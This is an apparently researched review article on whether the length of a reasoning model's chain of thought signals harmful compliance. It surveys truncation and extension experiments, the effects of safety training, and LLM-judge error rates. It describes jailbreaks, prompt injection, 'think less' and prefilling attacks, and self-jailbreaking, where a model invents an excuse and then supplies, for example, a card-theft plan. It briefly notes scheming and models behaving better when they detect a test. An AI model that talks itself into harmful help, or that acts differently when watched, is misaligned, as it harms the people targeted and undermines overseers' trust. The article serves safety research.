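# Reasoning length as a warning signal of unsafe compliance in reasoning models

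## Reasoning traces, refusals and how length is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the text it then writes for the user is the final response. The extra working helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. OpenAI's developer guide says traces can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The large providers report the number of tokens in a trace because they charge for them. Some safety researchers think an unusually long trace could be a sign that the model is about to help with a harmful request. Others expect long reasoning to make models safer, or expect length to reveal very little.

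Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, includes a harmless example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In its trace, Claude names the Euclidean algorithm and then works through the divisions: 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. The final response comes after the trace and sets out the method again under a heading.

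The model produces the trace and the response in the same way, one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Special markers show where the trace stops and the response starts. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the prompt, so its first words ("Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can") already commit it to refusing or complying. A reasoning model can settle whether to refuse before the trace, during it or at its end, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out.

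They also checked whether the outcome depends on the trace. For each of 1,946 prompts they generated five traces, then five final responses from each trace, and scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four open models, scores varied less among responses that shared a trace than among responses that shared only a prompt, so the trace did affect the outcome. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a single trace averaged 0.003, which means the trace almost completely determined the outcome. Because the experiment held the whole text of the trace constant, it cannot separate the effect of the trace's length from the effect of its wording.

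### Refusal, compliance and the ground between

A refusal is a final response that declines the request. Harmful compliance is a final response that gives the harmful help the user asked for. A safe completion helps as far as is safe and leaves out the harmful part. For example, someone who asks how to make a poisonous gas at home might get a list of cleaning products never to mix and some first aid advice, but no procedure. Over-refusal is the error of refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

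Most of the difficulty in labelling responses comes from partial answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety labels, uses a five-level scale: explicit refusal, indirect refusal (the model seems to engage but redirects or holds back), partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. It counts partial compliance and everything above it as harmful. Its raters judged willingness, not quality, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted. The StrongREJECT evaluator, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, combines a yes-or-no verdict on refusal with measures of how specific and convincing the response is. A vague, half-hearted answer can therefore count as harmful on the five-level scale but score close to zero on StrongREJECT. The five-level scale also has no separate level for safe completions, and a strict rater could easily label one as partial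 compliance.

### Prompt sets and judges

Researchers mostly draw their requests from public collections. Harmful requests come from HarmBench (400 in its test set), StrongREJECT (which also includes an evaluator) and SORRY-Bench. OR-Bench supplies harmless requests that sound dangerous, which let studies measure over-refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues mixed prompts from all four with a fifth set, AdvBench, because they needed both refusals and non-refusals to compare. Given only blatantly harmful requests, a well-trained model may refuse nearly all of them. Studies usually summarize results on harmful prompts with the attack success rate, the share of those prompts that the model complies with.

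Labelling thousands of responses by hand takes a lot of work, so most studies use a judge, usually another language model. Two rates describe how well a judge performs when "harmful" is the positive label. The true positive rate is the share of harmful responses it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe responses it flags.

These rates vary widely between settings. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared its judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 that people considered safe (14 percent) and missed 3 of the 186 that they considered unsafe. Its mistakes came from reacting to a dangerous topic when the content itself was harmless. *AICompanionBench* (2026) ran 20 judge models over conversations between people and AI companions and found false positive rates from 3 percent to 90 percent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently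 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that verdicts also changed when researchers paraphrased or translated the same response.

The worst figures come from jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker has reworked to get past a model's refusals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters reviewed 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. I would not read this as the error rate of an ordinary study, because the raters saw only responses that the first judge had flagged. Some of the attacks also made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

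Judges of any kind normally read the final response and not the trace, so "safe" in most of the literature means only that the answer was safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a model that refuses to explain how to get mace past airport security, even though its trace goes through ways of concealing it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, call this pattern a leak, and the reverse, an innocuous trace before a harmful answer, an escape. They found that traces were more harmful on average than answers in all 15 models they tested, though by small margins. Most of the 18 safety classifiers that Wu and colleagues tried were less accurate on traces than on final responses.

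The handling of empty and unfinished responses is a smaller issue, but it can distort the apparent relation between reasoning length and outcome. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) counts empty responses as safe refusals, though it had only three. OpenAI warns that a token cap can cut a model off before it writes any visible answer, so a study that used a tight cap and the same convention would count some of its longest traces as safe. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded unfinished traces, which removes long ones from the comparison.

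### What can be counted

"Length" can mean thinking tokens (the tokens in the trace), response tokens (those in the final response), characters, or processing time.

Trace length and total output length are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives a sample usage record with 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking tokens, leaving roughly 36 for the response. In the sample from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Both companies include the trace in "output tokens", whereas Google reports thinking tokens and output tokens separately for its Gemini models. The difference matters because answers vary in length. A refusal may take one sentence and a set of harmful instructions several pages, so total output could distinguish refusals from compliance even if the traces were identical.

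Counting characters measures the length of a reasoning trace only if the trace itself is available, and often only a summary is. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France, and the reasoning summary runs to more than 70 words before a six-word answer. Anthropic uses a separate model to write its summaries, so their length also depends on how that model writes. Token counts are of limited use for comparing model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently.

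Processing time is the least precise of the four measures because it also depends on hardware, server load and display settings. According to Anthropic, hiding the thinking text makes the visible answer start sooner, although the model thinks just as much and the price doesn't change.

None of the three companies returns the raw trace from the models it hosts. The raw trace is available from OpenAI's gpt-oss models because anyone can download and run their weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosting services can pass on the full text.

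| Models | Text of the trace | Thinking-token count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A summary or an empty field; empty by default on the newest models | Yes, within the output total |
| GPT, hosted by OpenAI | A summary, on request | Yes, within the output total |
| Gemini | A summary, on request | Yes, separate from output tokens |
| gpt-oss, open weights | In full | Anyone running the model can count |

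An outside observer of a hosted model can therefore know exactly how long the trace was without being able to read it, which explains much of the interest in length.

### Scoring a signal

Suppose a researcher has six traces and a correct label for each final response.

| Trace | Thinking tokens | Final response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | harmful compliance |
| B | 800 | safe completion |
| C | 600 | harmful compliance |
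| D | 500 | harmful compliance |
| E | 300 | refusal |
| F | 200 | refusal |

An alarm that goes off at 500 tokens flags A, B, C and D. These include all three harmful cases, for a true positive rate of 1, and one of the three safe ones, for a false positive rate of 0.33. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.67. A useless alarm has a J of 0 and a perfect one has a J of 1. Raising the threshold to 850 tokens removes the false alarm but catches only A, and J falls to 0.33. Researchers often report the best J over all thresholds, which makes the signal look better than it is unless they then test the chosen threshold on fresh data.

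AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case ranks above a random safe one. Three harmful and three safe traces make nine pairs, and the harmful trace is longer in all but two of them, B with C and B with D. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the *shorter* traces tend to be the harmful ones. JailJudge, one of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reads the response itself, yet its AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.64 on the outputs of one attacked model.

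Errors by the judge change these numbers. Trace B ends in a long, careful safe completion on a dangerous topic, the kind of text the judge in *SARSteer* tended to flag. If a judge labels it harmful, every harmful trace is longer than every safe one, and the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 1. Random labelling errors usually pull AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that correlate with length can push it either way. Neither AUROC nor J reflects how rare harmful compliance is in real traffic, which determines how many alarms would be genuine.

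### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Natural length is how long a trace runs when the model stops by itself, while forced length is set from outside by cutting the reasoning short or making it continue. Natural length can predict harmful compliance even if forcing a different length doesn't change how often the model complies. For instance, ambiguous requests might produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Length would then be a fair predictor, but cutting the traces short might not make the model any safer. Conversely, extra reasoning might make a model more careful on every prompt even if length is a poor predictor of which answers will be harmful.

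The distinction between natural and forced trace length is not entirely clear. Developers can choose an effort level, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance on how much the model thinks. At the lowest level, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. The same prompt therefore has a different natural length at each setting, so a comparison has to hold the setting fixed. Google lets developers set a budget in thinking tokens for some Gemini models, but notes that the model may run over or under it. A researcher needs control over the text to stop a trace at an exact point and make the model answer from there, which usually requires open weights.

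There are three competing views on these questions. The first is that long or hesitant reasoning is a warning sign, because a model needs more thinking to comply with a harmful request than to refuse it. The second is that longer deliberation makes models safer, because it gives them more opportunity to recognise the harm and apply their safety rules. The third is that the prompt and the opening of the trace largely determine whether the model complies, so the length of the rest of the trace is a poor predictor of this.

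## The case that long reasoning warns of harmful compliance

A model needs little reasoning to refuse a harmful request. Safety training gives it much practice at refusing, and most refusals follow the same pattern of an apology, a brief reason and perhaps an offer of other help. Complying takes more text because the model has to choose a method, order the steps and fill in the details. A model with safety training may also raise objections in its trace and then argue against them. If this is right, models should use more thinking tokens before harmful compliance than before a refusal.

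Failure-First, an independent project that tests AI models with adversarial prompts, calls the short route a "fast-path refusal", in which the prompt matches a learned pattern and the model declines briefly. A reasoning model can leave that route when it starts to weigh the context and intent of the request. *VerbosityGuard*, a later paper from the same project, adds that safety training teaches models a short refusal template, whereas they comply in their wordier default style. However, that explanation concerns the final response, and a one-line refusal can follow a long reasoning trace.

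Research on reasoning in general offers some support. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excessive reasoning often starts when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later deliberation. A harmful request could cause such a conflict if the model is first inclined to refuse but the demands of the task then push it toward complying. The survey does not apply the finding to refusals, so the link to safety is only an analogy.

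### The Failure-First figures

In early 2026, Failure-First published averages that seemed to support the argument, drawn from a collection of 32,465 adversarial prompts and 144 models.

| Verdict on the final response | Mean thinking tokens | Mean response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 1,288 | 2,149 |
| Partial answer | 861 | 1,575 |
| Refusal | 737 | 1,147 |

Traces before compliance were about 1.75 times as long as traces before refusal, and traces before partial answers fell in between, as the argument predicts. Failure-First suggested that trace length could serve as an early-warning signal with almost no overhead, but acknowledged that legitimate complex questions also produce long outputs. The project later withdrew the claim about thinking tokens, and the original figures were weaker evidence than they seem.

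The project reported a Cohen's d of 0.374, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. The gap is 551 tokens, so the standard deviation must be nearly 1,500 tokens, larger than either average. Many refusals must therefore have followed longer traces than many compliant answers did. If trace lengths followed a bell curve, a d of 0.374 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60. Token counts rarely follow a bell curve, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that the signal was weak even before the withdrawal.

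A separate analysis, Failure-First's *Corpus Pattern Mining*, found a smaller gap, with an average of 951 thinking tokens for compliance (444 results) and 744 for refusal (347 results). Partial answers averaged 739, about the same as refusals. Thinking made up a larger share of the output in refusals (42 percent) than in compliance (35 percent) because compliant answers were much longer. Neither set of figures fits the idea of a fast path to refusal very well, since a model that writes more than 700 tokens of reasoning before it declines is doing something slower than matching a pattern.

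Language models graded all these results, so the problems with automated judges described above apply here. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) presents the project's larger collection as an internal report, and language models graded that too. The averages also pool many models and prompts, so harder prompts or models that produce longer reasoning could account for the gap.

Failure-First also compared whole models. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, complied with 56 percent of 159 adversarial prompts. On overlapping but not identical sets of prompts, Gemini 3 Flash complied with 2.6 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.5 percent and GPT-5.2 with 10.2 percent. The project took this as a sign that reasoning creates a weakness. But the four models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, including their safety training, and the three that Failure-First counts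 as non-reasoning models can all reason before they answer. A better test varies only the reasoning within a single model.

### Cutting the trace short and drawing it out

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, ran that test on six open models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. The models range in size from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT and from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts modelled on tactics from real conversations.

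Each model answered under four conditions. In the default condition, it reasoned until it stopped on its own. For no thinking, the researchers inserted an empty trace, so the model went straight to its answer. For short thinking, they supplied a one-sentence trace to the effect that the model could answer without thinking much. For extended thinking, they kept replacing the marker that ends the trace with the word "Wait" until they had made ten replacements or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

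The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge considered safe, rounded, first for StrongREJECT and then for WildJailbreak.

| Model size | Default | No thinking | Short | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 19 / 49 | 95 / 93 | 71 / 68 | 31 / 61 |
| 7 billion | 36 / 50 | 100 / 89 | 94 / 64 | 42 / 52 |
| 8 billion | 47 / 49 | 100 / 97 | 98 / 71 | 61 / 52 |
| 14 billion | 43 / 55 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 81 | 73 / 58 |
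| 32 billion | 51 / 57 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 92 | 76 / 59 |
| 70 billion | 55 / 67 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 95 | 87 / 74 |

Removing the trace made every model far safer. On StrongREJECT, the one-sentence trace improved safety almost as much for all but the smallest model, even though its wording favored answering. On WildJailbreak, it helped the smaller models much less.

Extended thinking was also safer than the default in every case, though always by a smaller margin than the two shorter settings. The default, with its intermediate length, was therefore the least safe condition, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more reasoning means more risk. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra text lets a model reconsider a harmful plan and abandon it. The inserted "Wait" could also prompt this by itself, so the improvement may come more from that word than from the added length.

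The scoring favors the no-thinking condition because the judge read the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. When Jiang and colleagues scored the two parts separately at default length, 22 percent of StrongREJECT responses combined a harmful trace with a safe answer. Deleting the trace would make those responses score as safer without changing the answer the user receives. But about 37 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with only a handful in the no-thinking condition, so the scoring explains only part of the effect.

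The same breakdown fits the idea that models plan harmful content in the trace. On StrongREJECT, about 4 percent of answers were harmful after a safe trace, compared with about 61 percent after a harmful one.

Jiang and colleagues also found that, at their natural length, unsafe responses from the 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to be longer than safe ones. But they counted the reasoning trace and the answer together, so longer answers alone could explain the pattern.

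In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested trace lengths between full and none. They capped the traces of three of the same DeepSeek models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) at 1,024 tokens, then lowered the cap in steps to single digits before switching reasoning off. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell steadily as the cap came down. The paper calls this a positive correlation between length and safety, but its data show the reverse. On WildJailbreak, attack success stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only when almost no trace was left.

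The difference between reasoning on and reasoning off was again very large.

| Model size | StrongREJECT, on | StrongREJECT, off | WildJailbreak, on | WildJailbreak, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 3.1% | 79.6% | 24.8% |
| 8 billion | 32.3% | 3.6% | 71.1% | 27.0% |
| 14 billion | 53.7% | 0.5% | 66.8% | 14.5% |

The exact values of these attack success rates depend on the judge. With reasoning on, the 8-billion model's rate on StrongREJECT is 32.3 percent in this table but 52.9 percent in the same paper's main results, which used a different judge. Still, no plausible judging error would account for a gap like the 7-billion model's. Switching reasoning off remains an unattractive safety measure, because it cut the 7-billion model's score on a mathematics competition from 50 to 19 percent.

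The flat stretch on WildJailbreak is a problem for using length as an alarm. These models could comply with jailbreaks, which are among the cases an operator would most want to catch, after only thirty-two tokens of reasoning. That is a sentence or two, too little to plan much or work through a list of objections. One explanation is that a jailbreak prompt often includes an excuse, such as a fictional setting or a research purpose, so the model doesn't need to come up with one.

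Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, also reports a higher risk of jailbreaks when models think before answering. Yang lowered the risk by adding text to the prompt to guide the thinking, which suggests that a model can become safer and still keep its trace. Hu and colleagues conclude in their survey that the poor safety of reasoning models comes partly from the thinking process. Their evidence that shorter traces improve safety comes from the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, so the survey isn't separate evidence on that point.

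The experiments with caps and inserted text all controlled reasoning length artificially. They show that letting these models reason can turn a refusal into compliance, but not that a model's naturally longer traces are the ones that end in harmful answers, which would have to be true for length to work as a warning signal.

### Self-jailbreaking

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how reasoning undoes a refusal. Yong and Bach studied models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or programming, without harmful material. In one example, a user asks for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The trace first describes card theft as a serious crime. Although the prompt doesn't mention security testing, the trace then raises the possibility that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences,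 and the model supplies a plan.

In other traces, the model assumes that the user is writing fiction, is merely curious, or lives in a country where the act is legal. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model provides the kind of excuse that an attacker would normally have to write into the prompt.

They tested nine reasoning models on StrongREJECT. The models these were built from complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60 to 95 percent. Under their strict criterion, any answer that scored above the minimum on a five-point scale counted as harmful, even if it gave only vague guidance. Self-jailbreaking appeared in the traces of 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. They used GPT-5 to identify it, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 250 traces.

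After the training, the models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When Yong and Bach asked reasoning models whether the prompts were safe, the models classified at least 95 percent of them as unsafe.

Failure-First found a similar pattern in its own collection. Of 801 compliant results with traces, 274 (34 percent) contained an explicit acknowledgement that the request was harmful or against policy. When a trace raised such a concern, the model still complied 44 percent of the time. But the other two thirds of the compliant results had no explicit objection in the trace, so this part of the argument for long traces as a warning sign applies to a minority of cases.

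Yong and Bach then examined the activations of one model, S1.1-7B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and certain patterns in them track particular properties. The researchers used one pattern to score compliance and another to score perceived harmfulness, which is how harmful the request appears in the model's internal representation.

Across 102 hand-checked cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model makes an excuse for complying, raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. To test whether the sentence caused these changes, researchers returned to the same point in the trace and had the model regenerate the sentence until it contained no excuse. With the replacement, the scores barely moved (−0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for perceived harmfulness). In a further test, they artificially raised perceived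 harmfulness just after the excuse, and larger increases led to more refusals.

This is strong evidence that a trace's content can change the outcome, but it isn't evidence about length. Yong and Bach set the thinking at 500 tokens for every model, which is shorter than the average trace before a refusal in Failure-First's figures, and a single sentence was enough to shift the scores. The excuses also made ordinary chat models more likely to comply when they were added to the prompt instead of a trace. Even before writing any reasoning, S1.1-7B scored higher on compliance than the model it came from, so part of the change came before the trace.

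Some evidence suggests that length has an effect of its own. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that an internal signal associated with refusal weakened in Qwen3-14B, an open model, as the preceding reasoning grew longer.

As a remedy, Yong and Bach retrained S1.1-7B from its original base, adding only about 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. Each safety example has a trace showing how to identify the relevant safety policy and apply it to the request. Attack success fell from 80.2 to 4.9 percent on StrongREJECT and from 90.7 to 19.7 percent on WildJailbreak, with no loss of reasoning ability. A model based on Llama improved by similar amounts. But about 37 percent of the retrained model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in their traces, so an alarm triggered by such passages would falsely flag those responses.

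Chen and colleagues instead trained models to decide on safety before the trace begins. With reasoning left on, attack success for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 66.0 to 5.4 percent on StrongREJECT and from 64.4 to 18.8 percent on WildJailbreak. The two remedies would have opposite effects on a length alarm. Chen and colleagues' models tend to refuse harmful requests without reasoning first, which recreates the fast path by design, so a long trace on a harmful request would be a reasonable cause for concern. The training examples that Yong and Bach used teach a model to write several paragraphs about policy before a one-line refusal, so a long trace from that model could just as easily mean that the safety training is working.

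## The case that longer deliberation makes models safer

A user may disguise a harmful request by writing it in code, setting it in a story or surrounding it with plausible reasons. A model that reasons before answering, instead of relying on its first impression, can work out what the user is asking for, recall the relevant safety rule and check its planned answer against it. On this view, unusually short reasoning is a warning sign because the model may have skipped those steps.

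### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI applied this idea to its o-series reasoning models through a training method described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The company argued that earlier models failed partly because they had to respond instantly and had learned the safety rules only indirectly, from labelled examples.

The method starts with a model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy in front of each training prompt and has the model produce a trace and a response that refer to the policy. It then deletes the policy text from the prompts, filters the examples for quality and trains the model on them, so that the model learns to recall the policy. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the policy scores the responses.

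In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic site so that the police can't trace them. The question is in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, and the user tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the question, notices that the user wants to evade the police, and concludes that the cipher is a trick to get past the policy. It then refuses in one sentence. Because o1 reasons through several steps instead of refusing quickly, an alarm for long traces might well flag this response.

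OpenAI reported that o1 complied with fewer StrongREJECT jailbreaks than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The results are more impressive together because a model can resist jailbreaks just by refusing more of everything. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as its reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

OpenAI later used the same kind of training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. According to its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, o3's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. However, the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized they were being tested.

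### Giving a model more time under attack

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. The researchers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and varied how much reasoning they requested from the models.

Many of their tests had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags, where the attacker had planted instructions to answer 42. For an attack of any given strength, the success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page. In one exception, an attack that asked for seven times the correct answer also failed when the model did very little reasoning,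 apparently because the model couldn't work out how to follow the attacker's instruction.

More reasoning had mixed results against harmful requests. The researchers combined 60 such requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. By this strict measure, more reasoning made the models much more robust. But when another AI model rewrote the requests, with up to 25 tries at each, it soon succeeded no matter how much the target model reasoned. Rewording requests in the past tense also raised one attack's success rate from under 5 percent to as much as 25 percent, and extra reasoning didn't seem to help.

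Zaremba and colleagues think that many of the attacks counted as successful did not cause real failures. When asked how people used to get away with plagiarism, for example, the model gave a general account of copying and paraphrasing, which the grader marked as harmful. In their explanation, extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but can't make up for a rule that is vague or that the model never learned.

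They also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The last row shows how often attacks that worked at one level also worked at another.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

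On average, the attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, and each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

The argument for treating short reasoning as the warning sign comes from what Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack, in which the attacker adds text that gets the model to reason less. The attack worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. The researchers point out that operators could catch such attacks by flagging traces that use unusually little compute.

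Another of their results supports the opposite alarm, one that flags unusually long reasoning. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount. The researchers describe models caught in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". Requesting more reasoning made the models safer on average, but an alarm has to rely on the length a model produces on its own at a given setting, so the result about unusually long traces is more relevant. Whether it applies to harmful compliance is less certain, because much of the study concerns arithmetic and planted instructions, and because a harder problem could cause both a longer trace and a failure.

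### Repeating the test on open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced the traces to lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens, extending short ones with the word "Wait", as Jiang and colleagues had done.

Longer reasoning again helped against planted instructions. QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, ignored them about 35 percent of the time with 100 thinking tokens and about 75 percent with 16,000. Its success at protecting a secret in its prompt also rose, from around 60 to 80 percent. In both tests the prompt contained explicit directions on how to behave, so a longer trace gave the model more opportunity to notice and follow them.

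Longer reasoning brought no such gain for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of SORRY-Bench prompts at every length, and the other models' rates also changed little. The truncation experiments described above found a similar plateau for jailbreaks, with a large change only when almost none of the reasoning trace remained. Wu and colleagues started at 100 tokens, so they would have missed a similar change at shorter lengths.

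*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and proposes that the benefit depends on how closely an attack resembles the model's training data. If so, deliberation should do more for a model like o1, which has learned a detailed policy, than for an open model with little to recall.

Wu and colleagues got a different result when they judged the reasoning trace instead of the final response. As the traces grew longer, the models' robustness to harmful requests dropped by 20 to 40 percent. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent.

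Simple probability explains some of this decline. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a trace of *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The formula assumes that the risk never drops below *p*, which is doubtful once a trace has reached a decision to refuse and the remaining tokens only work out the wording.

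Harmful text in a trace matters most when users can read it, since they could copy instructions from it even if the model ultimately refuses. Hiding the trace doesn't fully solve the problem if the model can use other software while it reasons. In a simulation of this, one model's robustness fell from 100 to about 87 percent as its thinking budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

### Rarer harmful answers with more detail

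Attack success rate measures how often a model complies, but a vague answer can do less damage than a detailed one. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, built a mathematical model that includes both. They treat a text *T* as a set of topics *P*₁ to *P*ₖ and define its total harmfulness as

*H*(*T*) = *f*(*P*₁)*h*(*P*₁) + … + *f*(*P*ₖ)*h*(*P*ₖ),

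where *f* is how dangerous a topic is and *h* is how much detail the text gives about it. A harmless topic has an *f* of zero, so no amount of detail makes it harmful.

The AI model treats some content as safe to write, and people would consider part of that content dangerous. Lu and colleagues call the dangerous share *V*. Expected harm is *V* multiplied by the average harmfulness of the dangerous content.

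At each step of reasoning, the AI model reconsiders the request and reclassifies some of the content as unsafe. Suppose the range starts with 100 units of content, 20 of them dangerous, so *V* is 0.20. If one step removes ten units, five of them dangerous, then 15 of the remaining 90 are dangerous and *V* falls to about 0.17. Reasoning also adds detail to what the model writes. In this example, expected harm rises if the extra detail makes the dangerous content over 20 percent more harmful.

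The protective half of this trade-off follows almost directly from Lu and colleagues' assumption that reasoning removes a disproportionate amount of dangerous content. Their account doesn't allow for reasoning that makes a dangerous request seem acceptable, but Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models reasoned this way. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) also reports that safety considerations in a trace don't always lead to a safe response. The point about detail holds up better and suggests that both sides could be partly right. Longer reasoning could make harmful answers less common but make those that remain more useful to an attacker.

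### Comparisons across many models

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models. GPT-4o divided each trace into short passages and labelled each passage by its purpose, such as inferring what the user wants, raising an ethical objection or giving harmful content. A trace's risk density is the share of its tokens in passages labelled as giving harmful content. The researchers also rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 3.

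Risk density had a Spearman correlation of about 0.92 with answer risk. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Response complexity, which combines length with average sentence length, had a correlation of about −0.53 with answer risk, so models with longer, more complex responses tended to be somewhat safer. Gao and colleagues conclude that long responses are not inherently risky.

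These correlations are weak evidence about whether length works as a warning signal. Each compares 19 model averages, so it can't show whether a given model's longer traces are its safer ones. The complexity score also covers the whole response, not just the trace. Among the seven DeepSeek models, average complexity ranged only from 43.6 to 45.0 on a 100-point scale, while answer risk ranged from 22.9 to 67.6. Even risk density had exceptions. The smallest Qwen3 model and the largest DeepSeek model both had a density of about 23 percent, but the Qwen3 model's answers scored nearly three times as high for risk. Measuring density also requires the text of the trace, which customers of hosted models usually can't get.

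Gao and colleagues also switched thinking on and off in the Qwen3 models. Thinking raised the risk for the smallest model, lowered it for mid-sized ones and raised it again for the largest. They attribute the increase in the largest model to a tendency to help with everything, where the model finds an innocent premise for a harmful request.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 32 open models. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and a thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Li, Zhen and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of reasoning and self-reflection. But the models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 also reason, and they were among the least safe. After this training, the success rate of attacks on one Llama model under a misleading prompt rose from 7.9 to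 58.6 percent. Differences in safety training could therefore account for much of the ranking.

Reasoning helped against one kind of attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's response. No such attack on AdvBench succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B with thinking on, but 35.2 percent of the strongest ones did with thinking off. Longer deliberation gives a model the chance to correct a response that has started badly.

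Without an attack of this kind, models that let users turn thinking on or off tended to look less safe with it on. The table gives attack success rates on SORRY-Bench.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
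| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

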